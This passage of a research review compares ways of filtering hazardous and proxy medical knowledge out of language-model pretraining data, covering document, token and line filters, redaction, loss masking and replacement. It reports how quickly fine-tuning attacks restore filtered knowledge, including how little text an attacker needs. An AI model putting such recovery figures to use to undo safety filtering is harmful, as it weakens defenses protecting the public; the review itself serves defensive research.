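Chen and colleagues published their experiment in August 2025, the same month as O'Brien and colleagues' study. They scored every document for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not just biology, and trained a new model on the documents that scored below their threshold. To keep the comparison fair, they started from a larger pool of text, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

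They compared six ways to score a document:

- A small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules describing what counts as harmful.
- A comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful documents. If the second model predicts a text much better, the text is probably harmful.
- The same comparison, except that the second model sees harmful documents in its prompt instead of in training.
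- A very cheap classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighboring words.
- The density of names from a list of hazardous items.

They rated these methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. They left out the list of names because it covers only certain hazards. Since they had no labeled documents, they had models write the test set by answering harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. These answers were probably easier to sort than real web pages.

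Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model. Combining it with the list of names brought no consistent benefit. They also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, but this two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed from the generated test set, and that a short set of rules may be worse than labeled examples at capturing what counts as harmful.

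The small model on its own produced the fall from 33.7% to 30.8% on hazardous questions. Anthropic describes this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% relative reduction because it counts only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

- Without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- With the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Share remaining: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67%, a reduction of 33%

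This is a sensible way to measure lost knowledge, but it makes small errors matter more. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. Shifting the two scores by that much in opposite directions changes the reduction to as little as 25% or as much as 41%.

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters reduced proxy knowledge by 62–67%. This does not prove their method was better, because the two teams used different models, hazards and versions of the test. They also chose different thresholds. Chen and colleagues picked one that caused no significant drop in any harmless ability, while O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their study does not show how long the reduction would last.

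### What developers disclose

Few developers of widely used models describe their filters in this much detail. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports, mostly on models released up to 2024, to see how developers remove harmful text such as hate speech. They listed ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no method for filtering harmful text. In its report on Gemini, Google says only that it filtered out harmful content "based on our policies". In its report on Gemma, it mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Neither phrase shows whether Google deleted sites, documents or passages.

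Gemma's wording also groups together low-quality and harmful content, which need separate filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that favors text resembling web pages popular on Reddit. It removed 45% of the sentences in their sample but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who reports removing low-quality documents may therefore have left most of the harmful ones in place.

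Disclosures about weapons are hardly more specific. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about filtering harmful pretraining data, and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method or with what effect. They repeated this assessment in the 2026 conference version of their paper. OpenAI, for example, said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge for its open-weight model, but not whether it had removed whole sources, documents or passages.

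Chen and colleagues disclose more in their post, including that their classifier scored individual documents. But they report an experiment and don't say whether Anthropic uses this filter for its released Claude models. They describe the test model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of documents removed. Outsiders can therefore compare filtering units in published research, but can't tell which ones most commercial developers use.

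O'Brien and colleagues attribute the silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Security is also a reason to withhold some details, since a full blocklist or a set of removed documents could guide an attacker. But that doesn't justify withholding the unit of filtering, because disclosing that a filter deletes whole documents would reveal almost nothing about the hazardous ones.

### When one word condemns a page

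The most common objection to document filters is that they can discard a whole page because of a small part of it. This happened on a large scale in C4, a web corpus built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. To remove offensive text, its creators dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

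Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the pages this rule had removed. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

The rule also affected some groups more than others. It removed 42% of pages whose language most resembled African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those closest to White-aligned English. It was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

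Their figures also show that the rule removes long pages disproportionately. The corpus has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without the blocklist, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it, so the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and removing one discards more text.

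Defenders of document filters can reply that the one-word rule is at fault, not the choice to judge whole documents. A blocklist can select documents for closer review without deciding whether to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens." The word "pathogens" sends the document to the classifier, which classifies it as ordinary health advice and keeps it.

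In the annealing data, the classifier cleared 47% of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, or about 3.9 million. Keeping them reduced safety only slightly. The model trained with the weak filter, which kept these documents, averaged only half a point higher on proxy knowledge than the model trained with the strong filter, which removed everything the blocklist flagged. It also scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU.

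The classifier still made some odd mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found that it had rejected a news story about oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting .NET code, and a Wikipedia article about a cancelled 2020 college basketball tournament, which mentions COVID-19 only as the reason for the cancellation. They believe that most of the documents removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were harmless.

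Many of these errors probably come from the very low threshold. The filter removed a document if the classifier assigned even a 1.05% chance that it contained the target knowledge. The team also trained a model on data filtered at a 50% threshold, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the annealing stage. It kept 89% and 78% of the flagged documents, respectively. The team released this model but left it out of their main tests, so those results do not show how much proxy knowledge the higher threshold would let back in.

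Chen and colleagues' failed two-step filter shows that adding a second step does not always help. But their first step was already a good classifier, so it probably left fewer mistakes to correct than a crude word list would have. Their second step also relied on written rules, while O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of web pages that their first step had flagged. A second step seems most useful when the first takes little compute and is inaccurate, and when the second is trained on examples that resemble the documents it will judge.

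Even a perfect second stage saves only documents that are harmless throughout from deletion. It would correctly flag the mostly harmless thesis in the invented corpus, and the developer would still have to delete or keep the whole thesis.

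## The case for labelling passages and tokens

A token-level filter can cut the hazardous pages out of a thesis, or a hazardous sentence out of a document about something else, and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford made the strongest case for this approach in January 2026. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of a series of language models while leaving biology in, and compared the results with those of a document filter.

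Earlier work had suggested that models learn from very short passages. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English documents, a few of which contained a little French, and the model could use some basic French. A filter that sorted documents by their main language would have kept the ones containing French, since each was clearly in English. Other researchers later estimated how much each training token affects what a model writes, and found large differences within a single document.

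### How the labels are made

Text with every medical token marked is harder to find than labeled documents, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to mark the tokens. This is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because only a few features are active at once, many match something a person can name. One feature in the dictionary they used responds to "references to health and medical information", and another to research on a single drug.

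Their sparse autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The labeling took three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the description was medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of those features were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above average.
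3. They then checked the tokens next to each marked one, and marked any on which at least one medical feature was active at all. They repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

Rathi and Radford required two features to mark a token because a broad health feature can also respond to biochemistry. They then spread the marks to neighboring tokens so that they cover passages rather than isolated words. In "insert the catheter", only the last word is distinctively medical, but they want the filter to catch the whole phrase. The filter scores tokens one at a time but often removes several in a row.

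They also had to decide what counts as medicine, and mostly followed the subjects in the exams they would later give the models. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and immunology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology and pregnancy.

### Reading in both directions

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labeled a sample of 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages. They then used 8.2 million tokens from the sample, half of them medical, to train a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels.

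The classifier reads the text on both sides of each word to tell a medical "virus" from a computer one. In a sentence that begins "The virus spread through the hospital's", the next word could be "wards" or "network". An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its internal representation of "virus" can't take the later word into account.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one to predict each token from the text before it and the other from the text after it. They joined the two models' representations of each token and used a linear probe, a simple formula, to turn the result into a probability that the token is medical.

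They scored their classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a classifier with 90% precision but 50% recall scores 0.64. The final token classifier, with 224 million parameters in each direction, scored 0.894 on held-out web pages. A probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues adapted for their document filter, scored 0.812. The largest single gain came from switching to the paired design. But all six classifiers in the comparison process text in both directions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second direction adds.

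Rathi and Radford built a document classifier from the same pair of models, and it scored 0.941. The two classifiers were scored on different tasks, so this result doesn't make the document classifier the better filter. It decides whether a page is about medicine and can be right even when half the words on the page are not medical, whereas the token classifier has to get the individual words right. The labels also came from different sources, with Claude Sonnet 4 labelling the documents.

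Running the token classifier takes little computation compared with pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Passing every token through the classifier's two 224-million-parameter models would add about 8% to the computation needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.15% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

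### Comparing the two filters at equal strength

Rathi and Radford used models with 521 million parameters for their most direct comparison. They varied each filter's threshold so that it removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, trained a model on what was left, and measured how well the model predicted medical and biology papers. When the two kinds of filter worsened medical prediction equally, the token filter worsened biology prediction less. This result was consistent across the thresholds.

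The test favored the token filter in one respect, because Rathi and Radford removed off-topic tokens from the test papers with the same autoencoder method that had supplied the filter's labels. The medical score is therefore based mostly on the kinds of tokens the filter had learned to recognize. If the method misses some kind of medical text, the filter will leave it in the corpus and the test will not count it.

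They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated the compute slowdown, which is how many times as much compute a filtered model used as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the version of token filtering that replaces flagged tokens with a placeholder.

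When a developer increases the training text in proportion to a model's parameters, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The smallest model in the series has more than 22 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure may depend on extending the unfiltered trend below the sizes that Rathi and Radford measured. Even with a large error in that figure, token filtering would still reduce the model's ability to predict medical text much more than document filtering does.

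Both slowdowns grew with model size, because the filtered models improved more slowly on medicine as they got bigger. The protein models showed the same pattern. Rathi and Radford warn that the pattern could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

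The filter also has to run from the start of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the token filter about ten times less effective.

### Answering medical questions

A token filter directly affects how a model predicts medical tokens, so a test of text prediction may overstate how well the filter works. Rathi and Radford also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions.

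On two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The token-filtered models scored below the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. They matched it on other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology. The gap between the filters looks much smaller here than a comparison of 7,000 with 30 would suggest, partly because a model that is already guessing can't do much worse.

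Open-ended questions could show larger differences between the models. Rathi and Radford asked the models health questions that people often search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. According to the study's text, token filtering made the replies 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but the ratios in the figure caption are about 3 times for coherence and relevance and up to 20 times for correctness. Document filtering had a smaller effect. None of the filters did much harm to replies on other subjects.

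In sample replies to a question about how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave the correct answer, contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but listed the wrong bacteria. One token-filtered model cited bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another described a disorder of cell division.

### Putting the medicine back

Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which alters a trained model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject becomes close to random.

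At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as the RMU model to restore medical knowledge. The token-filtered models needed 3 times as much as the RMU model when the filter only masked the flagged tokens, and 13 times as much when it replaced them. By these figures, restoring the knowledge took about nine times as much text after replacing medical tokens as after deleting medical documents. The RMU model was much worse at medicine than any of the filtered models before fine-tuning, but it recovered most of the loss within a few steps.

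*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found filtering harder to undo than RMU. The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 million for a model trained without the biology data. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental text as well raised that only to 92 million.

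Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the token filter independently in November 2026, again with medicine as the proxy, and ran it alongside their own document filter at four model sizes. The next table shows how much worse the filtered models did on exam questions than an unfiltered one. The scores measure how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a larger number means more lost knowledge. The last column shows how much more fine-tuning the token-filtered model needed than the document-filtered one to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

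| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter | Extra fine-tuning needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.26× |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.51× |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.50× |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.16× |

These results confirm that token filtering removes more medical knowledge than document filtering and makes it harder to restore. They give less support to the claim that token filtering spares biology. In the smallest model, the token filter did 1.7 times as much damage to medical knowledge as the document filter and 1.6 times as much to biology knowledge. In the largest model, the figures were 2.4 and 2.3. Because the damage grew by almost the same factor in both subjects, the token filter acted like a stronger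 filter in this experiment rather than a more selective one.

This result does not contradict Rathi and Radford's. They compared the two filters at settings that reduced medical performance equally, whereas Glarou and Jaggi chose the token filter's threshold to match a different method they were testing. Glarou and Jaggi's biology score also rests on only 454 exam questions.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a much smaller gap in fine-tuning than Rathi and Radford did, about twofold at a billion parameters compared with ninefold at 1.8 billion. Model size may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is their stricter document filter. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch 99% of medical documents, which left less medical text for a token filter to find, but its precision was only 45%. The advantage of fine labels over document labels may therefore shrink somewhat when a developer is willing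 to delete many harmless documents.

The largest token-filtered model caught up at predicting medical papers after only about 230,000 tokens, or roughly 24 academic PDFs of the average length in Olmo 3's collection. But when Glarou and Jaggi checked the exam scores of their smaller models at the same point, the token-filtered model with 521 million parameters was still 2.34 worse than the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model was 1.54 worse. An attacker who wants correct answers would need more text than it takes to catch up at prediction.

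### How accurate the labels need to be

Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such mistakes matter, they flipped some of its labels at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained models on the result. A label is then wrong if the classifier was right and its label flipped, or if it was wrong and its label stayed the same. Flipping 5% of the labels gives:

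- Error rate = 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.95 = 14.9%

Small increases of this kind weakened the filter sharply. Once the error rate was already high, further mistakes made little difference.

Randomly flipped labels only roughly imitate real mistakes, which tend to repeat. A classifier that doesn't recognize a particular laboratory technique will miss it in every document, and the model may learn that technique as if there were no filter. Random mistakes are less likely to leave one topic completely unfiltered.

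A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work as a filter if it flags a lot of text, because it still removes a larger share of the medical tokens than of the others. Large models can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though the extra filtering makes them somewhat worse at everything.

Token labels can be hard to get, because a small model's autoencoder might have no features for a specialized hazard, but a token classifier can learn almost as well from labels on whole documents or sentences. Rathi and Radford used classifiers trained this way to filter training data for models of up to 521 million parameters. These filters worked only slightly less well than the one built on token labels, though the gap widened as the models grew.

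Token classifiers also learned better than document classifiers from labels produced by a weak classifier. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on a pair of 13-million-parameter models, used it to label new text, and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did consistently worse when both classified documents. One possible reason is that the same text supplies millions of labeled tokens but only thousands of labeled documents, and having more examples may help a classifier average out errors in the labels.

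This makes fine-grained labels more practical for weapons-related text, where few people are qualified to judge a passage. Experts could label documents, as they already do for document filters, and a token classifier could identify which parts of each document to remove.

### Filtering by line or sentence

Developers can also remove individual lines or sentences. A person can judge a passage of this length, and removing it leaves most of the page intact. Many developers already clean web text this way to improve its quality. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the lines in a sample of web pages, then trained a smaller classifier to do the same across 10 billion tokens. Models trained on the filtered text scored higher on a test of commonsense reasoning, even with up to 25% less data.

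However, line breaks don't reliably mark where a passage starts and ends. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025), which describes a search for web text in Creole languages, notes that poorly structured pages can produce extremely long lines. These may contain a few of the target words by chance, so the project divides each line's score by its length. Rules that drop very short lines remove menus and other clutter but can also delete dictionaries. Hazardous text would raise similar problems, since a list of reagents has short lines and a badly extracted PDF may have hardly any line breaks.

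Some projects filter lines for one purpose and documents for another. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model, used both kinds of filter to reduce 4.83 trillion words of web text to 0.94 trillion. It removed a document for profanity only when the share of profane words passed a set limit, so a page with one or two such words survived. This avoids the worst mistakes of C4's one-word rule while still removing only whole documents.

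The closest match to a passage-level safety filter comes from work on privacy. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for passwords, account numbers and other private details in program code. They slid a four-token window along the text and used a publicly available language model to estimate how likely each window was. Because private details are hard to predict, the researchers kept the new model from learning any window that was too unlikely. In a pretraining experiment, the share of planted private details that an attacker could recover fell from 97% to 2% at the strictest setting.

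This shows that a filter can remove specific facts from a model by acting on very short passages. Surprise would not be a good signal for finding hazardous science, because a published laboratory method may be quite predictable to a model that has read similar papers, while an unusual but harmless sentence may be surprising. Developers would have to keep the short windows and replace surprise with some measure of hazard. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

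### When the topic is not the hazard

Rathi and Radford's filter labels a token as medical based on its subject, but a weapons hazard may not have a distinct subject. When the danger lies in the order of ordinary laboratory steps, a filter that works by topic could keep every step, or remove the same steps from harmless manuals too.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge much of this problem. They would ideally remove exactly the tokens that improve a dangerous capability, but their filter removes tokens that convey knowledge of the subject. They also say that classifier-based filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, though they still consider it safer than relying on current post-training defenses.

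Unlearning, another defense, faces the same difficulty. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that hazardous and harmless tasks in dual-use fields share vocabulary, sentence structure and ways of reasoning, so training a model to forget the hazardous tasks also makes it worse at the harmless ones.

Test results also suggest that a model can know a subject well but know less about its hazardous parts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, includes 3,773 knowledge questions related to chemical and biological weapons. Models scored up to 16.8 points lower on a subset of 138 questions about "enabling" knowledge than on the full set, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower. General science scores therefore overstate how much a model knows about the hazard itself. Likewise, a filter could lower a model's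 general score in a subject without removing the few facts that matter most.

A token classifier reads the surrounding text, so in principle it could learn to recognize a dangerous combination of steps if someone labeled enough examples. But Rathi and Radford's classifiers read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so steps several pages apart would never appear in the same input.

Document labels may not help much here either. They worked for medicine because medical words are common in medical documents and rare elsewhere, so a classifier could infer which words led to a document's label. If a hazardous document consists of ordinary steps, the same words will appear in many harmless documents, and the labels will give the classifier little basis for marking them.

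Glarou and Jaggi found a hint that the text around the medical tokens matters. Besides filtering, they periodically trained their models to become worse at predicting medical documents. Applying this training only to the medical tokens harmed performance on biology less than applying it to whole documents, but it also left the models easier to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that mistakes in the token labels explain part of the difference.

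### Labeling the hazard directly

Developers of safety filters for chatbots already label tokens by harm instead of topic. These filters check a model's reply as it appears and stop it if it becomes dangerous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter whose developers find where the harm begins in each unsafe reply, then label every token before that point safe and every token from there on unsafe. An ordinary word can therefore be labelled safe in one reply and unsafe in another, depending on what came before it.

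*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how to automatically find the point where a reply becomes unsafe, given a reply labeled unsafe as a whole. The developers cut the reply off after a given token, have language models continue it, and check how often the continuations are unsafe. Models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways, so the developers also ask another model whether the cut-off text is already unsafe. They place the start of the harm at the first token where both checks indicate that the text is unsafe.

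A pretraining filter could apply this method to a sequence of ordinary steps and mark the step at which the procedure becomes dangerous. The filter would still leave the earlier steps in the corpus, and it would mark everything after that point, which makes sense for a short reply but not for a thesis that returns to harmless material in the next chapter. Running several models at many points in every document would also take far too much compute for trillions of tokens, so a developer would have to label a sample and train a smaller classifier, as Rathi and Radford did.

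Another approach, proposed in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), is to train one model on harmful examples and another on useful ones, then score each token by how differently the two models predict it. Chen and colleagues tried a similar comparison on whole documents in their weapons experiment. The scores can reflect more than subject matter only if the harmful examples differ from harmless text in more than subject matter.

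Researchers can also measure a token's influence, which comes closest to the ideal that Rathi and Radford describe. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, reports a test on one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The developers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the papers behind WMDP-Bio, and estimated how much each token had contributed to its score on the biology questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering.

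The estimates clearly identified tokens that mattered. But random removal is easy to beat, and the test did not include a filter based on topic, so it doesn't show that influence is a better guide than topic. The test also covered a short fine-tuning run, in which the developers could work backward from a known set of questions. A developer filtering a pretraining corpus would need a set of questions for every dangerous capability, and would miss tokens that help with tasks the questions don't cover.

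Better labels would still not stop a model from working out a procedure that no document contains. O'Brien, lead author on the document-filter study, has since raised this concern about filtering in general, arguing that open-weight models must be unable to recall hazardous knowledge or to reason about it in context. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

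### What medicine cannot stand in for

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Their results show that a filter can separate two neighboring subjects, but not that it can separate dangerous biology from the rest of biology, which uses much of the same vocabulary. Chen and colleagues filtered text about real weapons, but only by document.

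Medicine is also far more common than weapons-relevant text, and this affects precision. Suppose a token classifier catches 90% of its target text and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. If 20% of the corpus is target text, 92% of the flagged tokens will be correct, but that falls to 4% if only one token in a thousand is. The filter would remove only about 2% of the corpus in the second case, but its mistakes would probably fall mostly on closely related science.

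Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their method to remove passwords and other credentials from code. The scores separated credentials from ordinary code well. A random piece of a credential had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a random piece of ordinary code. But there was so much more ordinary code that any single threshold flagged too much of it, and F1 reached only 0.471.

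Another limit is that Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained. They point out that such labels become harder to get as models grow, so a developer training the most capable model available would have to rely on labels from weaker ones. Their experiment with weak labels suggests that token classifiers can make up some of the difference, but the mistakes in those labels were about what counts as medicine. Most educated readers could correct those mistakes, but few people could spot similar ones in a description of a new laboratory method.

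## Redacting, masking or isolating a flagged passage

A developer who keeps a document with a flagged passage still has to decide what to do with the passage. They can edit the text, or leave it alone and change how the model learns from it. Suppose a filter flags the middle sentence of this harmless paragraph:

*The station clock stopped in 1911. Ana wound the spring eleven turns and pushed the pendulum to the left. It has kept good time ever since.*

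The table shows six possible treatments.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and join | The station clock stopped in 1911. It has kept good time ever since. | Teaches the model to predict both sentences |
| Replace | The station clock stopped in 1911. (Text removed.) It has kept good time ever since. | Teaches it to predict the first and last sentences |
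| Rewrite | The station clock stopped in 1911. Ana repaired it. It has kept good time ever since. | Teaches it to predict all three sentences |
| Mask the loss | The original paragraph | Teaches it to predict the first and last sentences |
| Train against | The original paragraph | Also makes it worse at predicting the middle sentence |
| Isolate | The original paragraph | Stores what it learns from the middle sentence in parameters that the developer later removes |

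### Cutting and rewriting

Cutting the passage is the simplest treatment, but the joined text can be misleading. In the example, it now implies that a stopped clock keeps good time. Larger cuts at natural boundaries are less likely to cause this problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection prepared PDFs for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's software cut blank, repetitive and uninformative pages and joined the rest in order. If more than 10% of a document's pages contained repetition, it discarded the whole document.

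Rewriting a passage leaves no gap, but whoever does it has to recognize the hazard and replace it with something true. A careless rewrite could keep the eleven turns, or change them to twelve and teach the model something false. Reflection used language models to turn technical passages into tutorials and to judge whether the results were accurate and faithful to the source. A safety rewrite would be harder to check, because it should be faithful to everything except the hazard.

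### Redacting personal data

Developers already use placeholders for personal data. Reflection scrubbed sensitive personal data from all of Beam's pretraining text, and the developers of some open corpora publish their exact rules. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens whose developers searched web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page had five or fewer, they replaced each one with a placeholder that named its type. They removed pages with six or more, because they thought those pages were more likely to reveal other kinds of personal data.

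Under this rule, the developers redacted 0.02% of the documents in 25 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed 0.001%, a ratio of about twenty to one.

*The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed German text whose developers replaced bank account numbers, credit card numbers and web addresses with generic substitutes to keep the sentences intact. They published a list of the substitutes so that later users could find and change them.

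Software can find these details by their format, though some formats are more distinctive than others. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that, in three web corpora, 99–100% of the email addresses flagged by such searches were correct, compared with 87–92% of phone numbers and only 43–56% of IP addresses, which can look like software version numbers. The multilingual corpus described in *GlotCC* (2024) keeps phone numbers because the search patterns for them flagged too many other numbers.

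A laboratory method is much harder to delimit than a phone number, which has a clear beginning and end and can be removed by deleting its digits. A method may be spread over several paragraphs, a table of quantities and a figure caption, with one step described only by a reference to another paper. Most of its sentences may be routine, so even an expert has to judge where the hazardous part begins. Counting items, as Dolma does, would not work well either, because one sentence could matter more than six others.

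Experts have disagreed about what to redact even when reviewing only two papers. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the H5N1 ferret studies before publication. It recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, advice that NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls unprecedented. After reviewing revised manuscripts in March 2012, the board unanimously recommended publishing one paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of the other (NSABB, 2012). It still saw some potential for misuse, but new information had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits. The new information included clarifications in the manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data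 and security information, according to NIH, the US medical research agency. The board also concluded that the findings would directly help influenza surveillance, so redacting them would have withheld useful information from public health workers.

### Hiding the passage or letting the model read it

Loss masking leaves the text unchanged. Training software normally calculates a loss for each token, which is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Masking sets the loss for flagged tokens to zero, so the model is not directly trained to predict them.

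The flagged tokens remain in the model's input when it predicts what comes next, so the context stays coherent, but the model may learn to interpret the hazardous passage. In the clock example, it might learn that winding a spring and pushing a pendulum can make a clock keep time, because that helps it predict the last sentence.

Replacement prevents this by hiding the passage, but it breaks the context. If the next page of the clock story mentioned "Ana's repair", the model would have no way to identify Ana. Rathi and Radford tested both treatments with the same token classifier. To test replacement, they replaced each flagged token with a placeholder and also masked the loss on the placeholder, so the model did not learn to produce it.

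In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, replacement suppressed medical knowledge more durably than masking and took about four times as much text to undo. Replacement breaks the context, but this seems to have done little harm, since scores on other subjects hardly fell.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether the models could learn to refuse medical questions. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried new examples of each:

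- **Replacement:** The model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- **Masking:** The model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and did not refuse ordinary requests.
- **Document filtering:** The model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

These results support replacement when a developer wants to keep a whole subject out of a model. They are weaker evidence about a filter that hides a few sentences in a paper and leaves the rest of its subject in place. The model would still have trained on plenty of closely related text, so the hidden topic might be less unfamiliar to it and harder to recognize as something to refuse.

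### Does a gap reveal too much?

Models seem able to recognize a filtered subject even without placeholders, which weakens the objection that placeholders show the model where something is missing. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to distinguish medical tokens from others. It worked only marginally less well on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Masking leaves no gap in the text, so models can't be relying on visible gaps alone.

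The filtered models seemed to have learned little about the subject they recognized. When Rathi and Radford tried to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease in the same way, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suspect that filtered models mainly distinguish the kinds of text they have trained on from the kinds they haven't. That ability would help a developer who wants the model to refuse dangerous questions, but not one who wants to set different rules for different medical topics.

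A gap could reveal more to people who can read the corpus, because anyone can search a published corpus for placeholders and look up the original pages. Cutting out the passage and joining the text on either side makes the deletion less obvious, but comparing the corpus with Common Crawl's archive would still expose it. A developer could keep the redacted documents private, but outside researchers could then no longer check the filter.

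The placeholder can also give away information. Using one for each token reveals the length of the missing passage, which a single placeholder would hide. Dolma's placeholders indicate the kind of detail removed, which is harmless for a phone number but would be unwise for a weapons method. With any of these placeholders, a model may still infer the missing content from the surrounding text, depending on what else the developer leaves in.

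### Learning to understand risky text without producing it

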